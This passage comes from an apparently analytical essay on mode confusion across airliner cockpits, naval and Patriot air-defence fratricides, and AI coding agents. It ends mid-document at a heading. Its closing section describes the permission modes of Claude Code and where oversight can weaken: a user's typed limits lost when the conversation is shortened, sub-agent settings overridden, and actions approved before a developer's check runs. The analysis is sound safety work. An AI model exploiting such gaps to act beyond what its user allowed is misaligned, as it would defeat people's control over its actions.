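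The misaligned heading was a setting error that made the data wrong. It resembles the descent setting at Strasbourg, which looked plausible for the mode the pilots may have had in mind. Iran has published too little about the operator's console to show whether it gave any sign of the error. Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's report as incomplete, and Iran was investigating its own armed forces.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

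The Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. On 22 December 2024 it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they returned to land. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later.

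The Gettysburg's crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports problems with two systems that should have identified them as friendly. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, along with distractions. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the ship's control room had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault.

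Because the cruiser's helicopter was landing, the crew also had to reduce their radar coverage until shortly before they fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account before the Navy released its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he alleges that the ship's software sometimes delayed messages identifying friendly aircraft, and that nobody had told the crew about this fault. He also writes that one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported it by pressing a button, but that the report got stuck in the computer. If so, the operator was in the same position as a pilot whose selection fails to take effect without warning.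 Eyer relies on unnamed sources. A Navy officer later confirmed an IFF software problem on many ships, which supports Eyer's general claim but not the details.

The public accounts describe the captain deciding to fire. None mentions confusion about the engagement mode, but the Navy removed so much from the report that such confusion remains possible.

The following table compares these three shootdowns with the two by Patriot in 2003.

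| Shootdown | Wrong mode | Wrong identity | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Possibly, in the IFF range gate | Crew took an airliner for a fighter | Another aircraft's IFF reply; a climb reported as a descent |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No | Crew took a jet for an anti-radiation missile | No IFF reply |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Probably | Crews took a jet for a ballistic missile | A false missile track |
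| Flight 752, 2020 | A wrong heading setting, but no known error over the engagement mode | Operator took an airliner for a hostile target | Bearings wrong by 107 degrees |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | None reported | Crew took jets for cruise missiles | Friendly identification missing |

All five crews had the wrong identity and some wrong or missing data. Only one shootdown probably involved the engagement mode.

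### What carries over from the cockpit

Cockpit research is most useful for explaining why crews had wrong data, because these errors often began with equipment whose state the crew could not see. The notation used for the cruise control also applies to the Gettysburg. Let s₁ be the state in which IFF works and an aircraft has not replied, and s₂ the state in which IFF has failed and a friendly aircraft's reply has not appeared. The operator sees an unknown contact in both states, so d(s₁) = d(s₂), but a missing reply is some evidence of an enemy in s₁ and almost none in s₂. The crew at Amsterdam similarly did not know that a faulty altimeter was controlling their throttles.

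Settings also interact in both fields. On the Gettysburg, landing a helicopter, a routine task unrelated to identifying aircraft, interrupted the radar picture that the crew used to identify them. On the Vincennes, if Cox is right, a track on one ship changed what a track number referred to on another ship.

Air-defence crews face similar time pressure to pilots, but it doesn't always follow a quiet period. Patriot crews wait through long stretches when nothing happens and then have seconds to act, like pilots when an autopilot disconnects in cruise. But the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were overloaded, because the Vincennes was already in a gun battle and the Gettysburg had been defending against an attack that night. The closest cockpit comparison is again Amsterdam, where the crew were working through a late checklist as their speed fell.

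### Where the comparison fails

An airline pilot has good reason to believe two separate altimeters that agree, because nobody is trying to falsify their readings. An air-defence crew has to consider that an enemy may have arranged the evidence, a point Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made when he endorsed the Vincennes investigation. An attacker could send a civilian IFF signal or none at all, and might choose to fly in an airline corridor. Iranian fighters that had threatened American forces a few months earlier had sent no IFF signal. Making a cue easier to read therefore helps less in air defence than in a cockpit, and may even help an enemy who knows that crews rely on it.

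A pilot who is unsure during an approach can usually abandon the landing, but a captain facing an unknown aircraft has no such safe choice. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy told its commanders that they need not wait to be fired on. Firing is also much harder to reverse than a wrong autopilot setting, because a crew that discovers its mistake after launch can stop the missile only while it is in flight.

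The confusion is also about something different. An autopilot's mode is a state of the computer, which could in principle always display it, whereas whether a contact is an F-14 is a fact about the outside world. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. An analyst using Rushby's methods could probably have discovered that "ready" meant "fire" under Patriot's standby arrangement, but no such analysis can establish whether a silent aircraft is friendly.

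Researchers also have much less evidence about air defence. Airline researchers have surveys, simulator experiments and observers' records from thousands of ordinary flights, and pilots can report incidents that did no harm. Air defence has no public equivalent. The Navy at first concealed that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and it has withheld large parts of the Gettysburg report. According to Air Force Times, the Gettysburg investigators found that the aircrew had shared their accounts because they were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing another such incident. Five shootdowns in 36 years show some of the errors that crews make, but not how often crews make them and catch them in time.

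### The case for a design-induced error

Official findings on these accidents tend to blame either the operators or the equipment. When the Vincennes findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they held the sailors responsible and cleared Aegis. Both verdicts can miss the cause, which is the argument for calling such accidents design-induced. "Operator error" suggests that the equipment gave a competent crew what they needed, while "machine malfunction" suggests that it departed from its specification. But a machine can meet its specification and still present information in a way that tired or hurried people will often misread.

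The altitude error on the Vincennes is the best example. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its data were accurate, but in the same endorsement he recommended looking into a display that would show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and more work on how the displays could support quick decisions. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude as a number but not which way it was changing. If the number went from 12,000 to 12,300 in ten seconds while a sailor was watching another contact, he would see only 12,300 when he looked back. He could not tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending unless he had remembered the earlier number or written it down.

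Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces this gap to a decision made more than a decade earlier. In *Machine Failing*, he cites the recollections of Matt Jaffe, who was an engineer in the mid-1970s at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such a system. He wanted the display to indicate changes in altitude, and says he ended up screaming at his boss about it. He also recalls that the Navy spent only one meeting of a few hours reviewing the software requirements.

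Even if the design caused the misreading, the misreading may not have caused the shootdown. Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. The contact was also flying straight at the ship from an airfield that the military used, and it had ignored repeated warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* gave the mistaken readings more weight, reporting that they had prompted Rogers to judge the aircraft a threat. Carlson's reasoning suggests that the readings could have mattered. He too had heard "F-14" and rejected it partly because the aircraft was climbing steadily, though he was not in a gun battle.

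"Malfunction" is partly the right word for the Gettysburg case, since the IFF software had a fault, but the fault alone did not cause the missile launch. The operators on watch did not know about the fault, and investigators found that the crew had not properly reported such failures up the chain of command. Designers could have made the failure more obvious, and the crew could have passed the information on at the change of watch.

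### Automation bias and organisation

Kahn and colleagues focus on automation bias, and compare Patriot with Aegis because the Army and the Navy use such similar systems so differently. The Army taught its crews to trust Patriot, whereas the Navy warns its sailors that Aegis equipment may fail. It also has several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. They conclude that an organisation can build a bias towards the machine, or towards human judgement, into its rules and training.

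The comparison is good evidence that organisation and doctrine matter alongside the interface. With the same automatic functions available, a Patriot crew and an Aegis crew would approach an unknown contact differently because of what their services had taught them. The comparison is weak evidence about which approach is safer, because the two systems have different displays and face different threats. Both services have also shot down aircraft they should not have, and nobody has published how many aircraft each system has correctly left alone.

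Kahn and colleagues attribute the Vincennes shootdown to a bias against automation. They say that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to take this in. Crowe, however, wrote that the sensors gave no clear indication that the aircraft was not an F-14. The civilian IFF reply and the altitude were available, but an operator had to interpret them. The crew also relied too much on another electronic cue, the military IFF reply. If researchers explain one shootdown by too much trust in automation and another by too little, they need evidence of what each crew trusted that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise the explanation is circular, the same problem Dekker and Hollnagel complained about in aviation.

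Automation bias fits the Gettysburg case better. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew's heavy reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft. The incident happened a month after Kahn and colleagues had described the Navy as the service that favours human judgement. Evidently, training people to doubt a system in general doesn't ensure that they will doubt it in a particular incident.

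### Ding's account of software development

Ding argues that most studies of military accidents start too late, because they look at how crews and commanders used a system after receiving it and not at how the military bought it. American defence software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. Operators get a real say only near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing interfaces, weaknesses that nobody discovers because no operator has tried the system in realistic conditions, and known hazards that stay in place.

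His clearest example of a known hazard is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The computer's timing error grew the longer the system ran without a restart, until it could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Engineers knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. The system had wrong data because of a hidden state, although here the result was a missed interception.

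Ding's best example of mode confusion is a ship collision. In August 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had put its steering system into a backup mode, which allowed crew at different stations to take control. The crew became confused about which station controlled each propeller's thrust, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the touch-screen design had made the operators' errors more likely. The cockpit research applies more directly to this accident than to air defence, because steering the ship, like flying an airliner, involved no enemy and no target to identify.

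Ding's positive example is the planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its Air Force developers worked closely with users throughout, and when the software had trouble handling the number of flights, they fixed it within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was one short operation and that an error in a flight schedule is very different from a missile launch.

Ding's main evidence has a more serious problem. If nearly all American military software came from the waterfall process, then nearly every accident that involves software will involve software built that way, whatever caused the accident. Showing that the process makes accidents more likely would require comparing systems built in different ways over many years of similar use. Ding's account is more convincing as an explanation of why a particular flaw survived than as a theory of why accidents happen. In that role,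 it supports the design-induced reading by explaining how flawed designs reach crews.

### Commanders' decisions

Commanders' decisions, not the interface or the software, explain why an airliner and a warship in a gun battle were in the same place. The head of the US Navy had objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into the confined waters of the Gulf, but the defence secretary overruled him. Rogers left his assigned station, and after his helicopter came under fire he took the Vincennes into Iranian waters against standing orders. The admiral who gave him permission to fire on the speedboats did not know he was there. In the Flight 752 case, Iran left its airspace open to airliners on a night when it expected an attack.

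The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group whose air defence it was supposed to direct. It took no part in planning that day's strikes. The fleet commander wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Eyer claims that the Navy has too few such ships and so certified the Gettysburg for deployment despite its substandard performance in training.

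These decisions explain why the crews faced such a difficult judgement, and the displays help to explain why they got it wrong. The Vincennes would not have shot down Flight 655 if it had stayed on station, but it might still have fired if it had been in the same place with a clearer altitude display. On the public evidence, the decision to close in on the speedboats probably mattered more than the display, although the altitude error is better known.

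### Can any error be blamed on design?

After an accident, investigators can nearly always think of a display that would have prevented it. If every such missing display counts as a cause, nearly every error becomes design-induced and the term explains nothing. The term therefore needs a test that an analyst could apply before the accident, such as whether someone had already identified the hazard.

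People had identified some of the problems before the accidents. Jaffe argued for the altitude indicator years before the Vincennes sailed. Patriot's testers had found that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or covered it in operators' training. US government auditors also criticised the testing of Aegis, drawing on interviews that ended months before Flight 655 was shot down, although the criticism Ding summarises is about unrealistic tests, not the altitude display.

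The reply is weaker for other errors. Some accounts call the swapped track number a freak occurrence. Ding answers that designers should have foreseen the danger of a computer reassigning numbers by itself, or at least added an alert, but the danger is easier to see in hindsight. Jaffe's warning also stands out because of what happened later. Engineers argue about many features, and nobody has counted the warnings that were not followed by accidents.

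Comparing crews who used the same equipment also tests the claim. According to The War Zone, more than 30 American warships were in sustained combat during the same period, and the IFF software problem was not limited to the Gettysburg. Yet no other American warship is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet in that campaign. The software fault made the error more likely, but something about this ship and this night must have mattered too. The comparison would be more informative if the Navy published its near misses.

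Operators and commanders also make choices. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". After the first report that the ship was firing at friendly aircraft, the officer in charge of the group's battle watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. These findings are hard to reconcile with a claim that the design left the crew no real choice. However, they are the military's judgments of its own people, and military boards have reason to concentrate on crews. Ding points out that the Vincennes report names its captain more than 70 times and never names the contractor. But the Gettysburg investigators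 also described the faulty equipment, which the Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves out.

Those who favour the design-induced reading can accept all this, because a captain can be responsible for a bad decision that poor equipment made more likely. The Navy replaced the Gettysburg's captain and has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. A new captain would have had the same IFF software, though better software would not have made the battle watch give the order to stop.

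## What reduces mode confusion?

Aviation has had the longest time to look for remedies. Manufacturers have tried to simplify the automation and make its state easier to see, airlines have changed how pilots train and monitor, and regulators have made some of these changes mandatory. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, because airline accidents are too rare to show whether any one remedy has prevented them.

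### Fewer and simpler modes

Merging modes leaves pilots with fewer to confuse. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing researchers who put the number of thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner at about 25. He also describes a system that Boeing designers developed from scratch, with seven modes for the whole flight, including landing and taxiing. Its display named what the aircraft would do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so that pilots would not have to memorise the rules behind each mode. The system was proposed for a future aircraft, and Rosenkrans reports no measured fall in errors.

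Designers have to simplify the automation's behaviour as well as cut the number of mode names. On the MD-11, similar annunciations could stand for very different flight paths, so merging two labels but keeping both behaviours would make the confusion worse. Analysts can check on paper whether the behaviour is simpler, using the state-machine methods that Rushby and others developed.

Manufacturers have nevertheless kept adding modes, for reasons that make sense individually. Designers told Woods and Sarter that they only provided what customers asked for, or that they had wanted to go further but had to stay compatible with an earlier aircraft or a supplier's standard equipment. New kinds of approach procedure also require automation that can fly them. The extra work falls to airlines, which have to teach each new mode, and to pilots, who have to remember it.

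Many airlines have simplified matters by forbidding some modes, but they may forbid one that newer procedures need. A ban also doesn't stop modes from engaging without a command. According to a December 2007 report, a Boeing 737-700 met another aircraft's wake during a turn, and its roll mode changed from following the selected heading to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot holds whatever attitude the aircraft has. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, when the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course.

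### Showing what the automation will do

Some ambiguous displays are easy to fix. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the A320's panel so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appears with four digits and no longer looks like an angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot who dials the wrong kind of number is now more likely to notice.

Confusion about most mode changes is harder to fix because the display already shows the change. When a Boeing airliner changes mode, a green box briefly appears around the new mode's name, but Boeing's research found that pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path. The researchers were trying to catch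 the pilots out, so the result does not give a rate for ordinary flights, but it shows that a correct label alone gives little protection.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) argues that automation should show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. He recommends pictures over numbers where a pilot has to combine several values. For example, a vertical situation display draws the planned climb or descent from the side, so a pilot can see that the aircraft is going to pass through an altitude without levelling off, rather than having to work this out from a mode name. In one of his simulator studies, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight management page containing an error still missed it, because the page was a cluttered list of similar-looking numbers.

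Another approach is to warn about the danger rather than the mode. In 2003 a US industry and government safety team recommended an alert for when the selected mode conflicts with the aircraft's energy, meaning its speed and height. A DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979 illustrates the problem. The captain apparently changed the autothrust mode while setting a speed, which made the autopilot revert to holding a fixed rate of climb. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold that rate after the engines could no longer supply enough thrust. Such an alert would work whatever the crew believed about their modes, but as with all alerts, crews who hear it in harmless situations will come to discount it.

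### Signals by sound and touch

Pilots look at a display only now and then, but they can hear or feel a signal wherever they are looking. In 1986 Monk reported that, in an experiment on ordinary computers, playing a different keystroke sound in each mode cut users' mode errors by a third.

Aaron Sklar and Sarter tried signalling changes in the automation by touch, using a pager-like device that vibrates on the wrist. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) summarises the experiment. Twenty-one flight instructors, with an average of more than 600 flying hours, took turns in a simulator. A third were alerted to changes by a visual cue alone, a third by vibration alone, and a third by both. The visual-only group detected 83% of the changes, while the two groups with vibration detected nearly all of them. In one case, pilots with the vibration responded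 in about two seconds, compared with five for the others, and they were about one second faster for most other events.

The improvement from 83% to nearly 100% is large, since it eliminated almost all the misses. But each group had only seven people, who were not tested as airline crews and who expected the device to vibrate. Pilots also sometimes missed a vibration while using the arm that wore the device.

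That limitation matters in a case like the MD-88's. A two-second response would have been quick enough, but the captain was operating the vertical speed wheel when the mode changed and might not have felt a vibration on the arm he was using.

An experiment with simulated drone control confirmed that people can also miss a change in a vibration, just as they can miss one on a screen. A vibration alerts pilots to a change but doesn't show what it means for the flight, which pilots in the eye-tracking study sometimes failed to work out. Sarter proposed spreading information over several senses, including peripheral vision, which she and Mark Nikolic found far better than conventional displays for catching a pilot's attention. Airliners already reserve touch for one urgent warning, the shaking of the control column before a stall, which may be effective partly because pilots rarely feel it.

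### Training and hand flying

Pilots who can recite what a mode does may still fail to use that knowledge, as the aborted-takeoff experiment showed. Training in realistic scenarios is meant to fix this by having pilots apply what they know in situations where they need it. For instance, a crew might have to abandon an approach at short notice and discover which buttons do not work.

Airlines tend to choose cheaper training. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. When teaching methods improved, competition pushed airlines to shorten training rather than raise its standard. Olson suggested desktop trainers that reproduce the main controls, because simulator hours are scarce and expensive. He also found that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice automation behaving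 wrongly. He thought they had forgotten much of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to replace it. This is one result from a small group, but it suggests holding a refresher after about a year or two on a new type, when pilots feel settled.

Pilots learn less from predictable training scenarios than their performance in them suggests. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency occurred as it had in training, but their responses were slower and varied more from pilot to pilot when the same emergency came unexpectedly. A scenario that pilots know about beforehand doesn't test whether they would recognise the problem.

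Hand flying gives a pilot something safe to do when he doesn't know which mode is active, though it does little to tell him the mode. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept this skill, using the same type of simulator. Instrument scanning and aircraft control had mostly survived, even in pilots who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Hand-flying only the last few miles to a runway in clear weather exercises the skills that had held up best.

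### Callouts and monitoring duties

Most airlines require pilots to read mode changes aloud. A callout forces the pilot to look at the annunciator and gives the other pilot a chance to object. A Flight Safety Foundation tool kit also recommends that pilots check they have the right knob before turning it, and compare the altitude on the panel with the one on the main display.

Pilots can call out only the mode changes they notice, and many happen when they have no reason to look. The US airlines' association therefore advised pilots in 1998 to scan the annunciator at intervals, not only after pressing a button. Even this may not help when the sign of trouble is a missing word, as on the MD-88.

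A second pilot is a limited check on mode confusion because the two pilots tend to miss the same things. They have the same training, see the same displays and have agreed the same plan. If each pilot independently missed 30% of mode changes, both would miss only 9% of them. Olson cites research that found the second crew member caught relatively few errors, and suggests using people outside the cockpit, such as controllers and dispatchers, as a further check.

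Olson adds that pilots of highly automated aircraft check particular indications to confirm what they expect, and no longer scan all the instruments in a fixed pattern. This works well for noticing when the automation fails to do something they are waiting for, but poorly for noticing when it does something extra. Monitoring the flight path itself avoids part of this problem, and would have done so at Amsterdam and San Francisco.

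### Management by consent

Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and may carry it out only after the operator approves. Patriot's semi-automatic mode works this way, and so do the approval prompts of AI agents. Requiring approval should prevent indirect mode changes altogether. In a survey, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent to automation that acts unless someone objects, mainly because it left them in control. When time was short or their workload was high, however, they leaned towards letting the automation act first.

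Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether requiring a pilot's consent before automation acts works as a safeguard. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught before consenting. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

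The conflicts were of two main kinds, both defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong for the flight. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. In the table of examples, the impossible clearance and the runway change come from Olson's work, and the other two are illustrations.

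| Conflict | Example | What the pilot needs to know to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The new altitude breaks a restriction elsewhere on the route | The other restriction |
| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The aircraft's present altitude |
| Automation does less than expected | The computer loads the new altitude but not the speed that came with it | What should have appeared |
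| Automation does more than expected | The pilot changes the runway, and the computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent | That the computer deletes them |

Pilots did much worse with implementation conflicts than with goal conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. The runway example shows why. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, so the old restrictions would no longer apply. If a controller only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, but the change the pilot approved removes them. He sees that the new runway is there, but nothing prompts him to check whether the restrictions are gone.

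The pilot approves the proposal as he understands it. If he misunderstands the automation, he will approve the wrong action for the same reason he would have failed to notice it in a fully automatic system. Requiring consent adds a pause and helps catch errors that are obvious from the proposal itself, but it does little to prevent errors caused by gaps in the operator's knowledge, which are the usual source of mode confusion.

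In a 1999 simulator study, Olson found that pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft when clearances loaded automatically into the flight computer. They were then less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was doing what they had approved.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automation was associated with poor detection of conflicts, as was high trust in air traffic control. A pilot who accepts whatever a controller sends has little reason to question a clearance. It is less clear why distrust of the automation didn't help, but a wary pilot still needs to know where to look. The result also suggests that complacency doesn't explain every missed conflict.

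The experiment could not show one further problem, because every descent in it contained a conflict. In service, nearly all proposals are sound. If 199 in 200 are, a pilot who approves every one without looking will rarely be wrong, so he is unlikely to learn from experience that he should check them.

These findings are not a reason to prefer the opposite arrangement, management by exception, in which the automation acts unless someone intervenes. When researchers had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through incidents under such a scheme, the controllers found it hard to justify intervening early and just as difficult to intervene late. Requiring consent is probably better when a wrong action would be serious and there is time to examine the proposal. It would work better still if the display listed everything that approval would change, including deletions, so that the pilot did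 not have to predict the changes.

### What regulators require

US and European regulators revised their rule on autopilots and flight directors together, and the US version, section 25.1329 of the airworthiness standards, took effect in 2006, its first amendment since 1964. The accompanying guidance lists known sources of confusion for manufacturers to consider, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike, a single knob that sets different kinds of target, and switches that move too easily. In one example of the last problem, reported in February 2007, a DC-9 first officer cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe in cruise knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold, and the aircraft climbed about 300 feet before the crew corrected it.

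The guidance is weaker on mode changes. It recommends an extra cue when an armed mode becomes active, such as a box or flashing for about ten seconds, but the A320 at Strasbourg already had such a box. Its advice on sound goes further. It suggests an alert when the autopilot has to keep holding the controls over to one side, so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects. A China Airlines 747 had no such warning in 1985. After an engine failure, its autopilot applied more and more control to keep the wings level. When the crew disconnected it, the force needed to hold the aircraft surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

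The broadest design rule is section 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013, after Europe had introduced an equivalent. It covers the equipment that the crew use on the flight deck and requires manufacturers to:

- give the crew the controls and information they need for their tasks, in a clear and unambiguous form;
- make the equipment's behaviour predictable and unambiguous, as far as it matters to the crew, and allow them to intervene;
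- enable the crew, where practicable, to manage the kinds of error that anyone can reasonably expect in service.

The last requirement puts the idea of design-induced error into law. If a manufacturer should have expected an error, it can no longer answer that the system performed as designed and the crew behaved erratically. The rule leaves much to judgement, because "practicable" and "reasonably expect" have no numerical threshold. It doesn't cover skill errors in manual flying. It applies mainly to new designs, and under US rules a manufacturer that modifies an existing type can often keep older standards for the parts it doesn't significantly change. Airliners stay in service for decades, so for a long time most pilots will still fly cockpits that predate the rule.

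In November 2013 the FAA issued a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall, fly with unreliable airspeed, and fly by hand at low speed and during departures and arrivals. The rule also strengthened training in monitoring. The FAA acted mainly because of the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, whose captain pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning, and a law that Congress passed in 2010. The training in unreliable airspeed and stalls would have been useful to Flight 447's pilots. The rule puts less emphasis on teaching what each mode does. The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing the flight path, which grew out of its second review, deals more directly with automation, but it isn't mandatory.

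Nobody knows how much these rules have reduced mode confusion. There are too few accidents to compare rates before and after the rules, and traffic, aircraft and training all changed over the same years. But by the Dutch survey's estimate, automation surprises are common enough that repeating the survey could detect a large change, particularly if it separated pilots of newer cockpits from the rest.

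### What the Army changed on Patriot

The changes to Patriot after 2003 focused on who could authorise a shot and how the system identified aircraft. After the standby arrangement failed, the next safeguard was to require Air Force approval for every shot. This works like management by consent, with the advantage that the person approving can see a wider air picture than the crew. Such approval would have mattered in the Tornado case, but it can take longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile.

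The Defense Science Board's task force called for operators to be more involved in what the battery did and to have more control over it, and noted that this would take new software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification of friendly aircraft. The software and the interrogator improved slowly, and work on both was still going on in 2018.

Hawley cared most about training, and the Army has since run an advanced course, known as Top Gun, for selected Patriot crews. But by 2013 the Pentagon's test office had found, in trials of two successive software versions, that training in ordinary units did not prepare operators for complex engagements. Many of the experienced operators in the second trial's unit had transferred out shortly before it began. The Army routinely moves soldiers between posts, so a unit can lose its expertise in supervising the system within a year or two,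 even if the course continues.

In 2017 Hawley judged that the underlying problem remained, because the Army still had not prepared its crews to supervise an automated battery. The test office's trials give this view some independent support. US crews are not known to have committed another Patriot fratricide, but this is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because for much of that time the batteries could not fire without outside permission.

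## Do people who supervise AI agents face the same problem?

People who supervise AI agents face a closely related problem. Using an agent is supervisory control, and current agents have modes with several of the features that confuse pilots. But researchers have mostly studied how people review an agent's actions, not whether people know which mode the agent is in. The argument that they experience mode confusion in the strict sense is therefore based mainly on how the agents work.

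### Permission modes

The clearest example is the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Anthropic describes six modes in its documentation for Claude Code, its agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In the following illustration, a user who has added no rules of her own asks Claude Code to tidy a project folder, and the agent chooses to delete three old files.

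| Permission mode | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent stops and asks her |
| Accept edits | The agent deletes the files without asking |
| Plan | In most sessions, the agent proposes the deletion and waits for her approval |
| Auto | A second AI model reviews the command and by default blocks it if the loss would be irreversible |
| Don't ask | The agent skips the deletion without asking |
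| Bypass permissions | The agent deletes the files at once |

Suppose a user types "tidy up this folder" and goes to lunch. In Manual mode she comes back to a question on the screen and three intact files, but in accept-edits mode the files are gone. If she thought she was in Manual mode, her vague instruction was a mode error, because it was safe only in that mode.

She could have looked at the status bar, which reads "accept edits on". But this mode also approves commands that delete, move and copy files in the working folder, so a user who reads the label correctly may still not expect a deletion.

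The names also don't show which modes are riskier. Auto mode sounds more permissive than accept edits, but it is stricter about this command because a second model, the classifier, checks it. In settings files, Manual mode is called "default", although new sessions now usually start in auto mode.

Users switch modes with Shift+Tab. In plan mode, this shortcut normally exits the mode, but if the agent has just finished its plan and is asking for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who tries to leave plan mode just as the request appears could approve a plan she has not read. The MD-88 captain had the same kind of problem when the autopilot changed mode while he was reaching for the wheel. Anthropic advises pressing Esc first, but this helps only users who know the advice and see the request in time.

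### Changes the user did not command

Claude Code also has indirect mode changes. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user. Approving the next action also resumes auto mode, which returns later reviews to the classifier. An administrator can switch off auto mode while a session is running.

Most of these changes make the agent more cautious by having it ask more often. Anthropic has also handled the case where the user changes mode while the classifier is still checking a command. The agent discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested, and normally asks the user instead. Rushby's state machines were meant to help designers find checks of this kind.

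A limit the user has typed is less secure. In auto mode, if she writes "don't push", meaning the agent should not upload her code, the classifier blocks uploads it would otherwise allow. But the classifier doesn't store her limit as a rule. It rereads the conversation at every check, and in a long session the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space, which can remove her message.

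In the notation used for the cruise control, let s₁ be a session that still contains her message and s₂ one that has lost it. If d covers only the status bar, then d(s₁) = d(s₂), because the bar reads "auto mode on" in both. Let e be the agent's attempt to upload the code. The classifier blocks e in s₁ but may allow it in s₂. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, because the software enforces such rules in every mode.

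A permission mode can also bypass a safeguard that someone set up elsewhere. For example, an agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and each can have a permission mode in its own configuration file. In auto mode, however, Claude Code ignores that setting and applies the main session's rules. Programmers who build products on the agent can write a function to approve or refuse its actions, but according to Anthropic, the agent can approve some actions before this function runs, depending on the mode.

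These examples come from one product's documentation. They show how confusion could arise, but they don't establish how often it does. Anthropic's documentation is also unusually detailed, and a less thorough developer's product might have the same problems without its documentation revealing them.

### What goes wrong in practice

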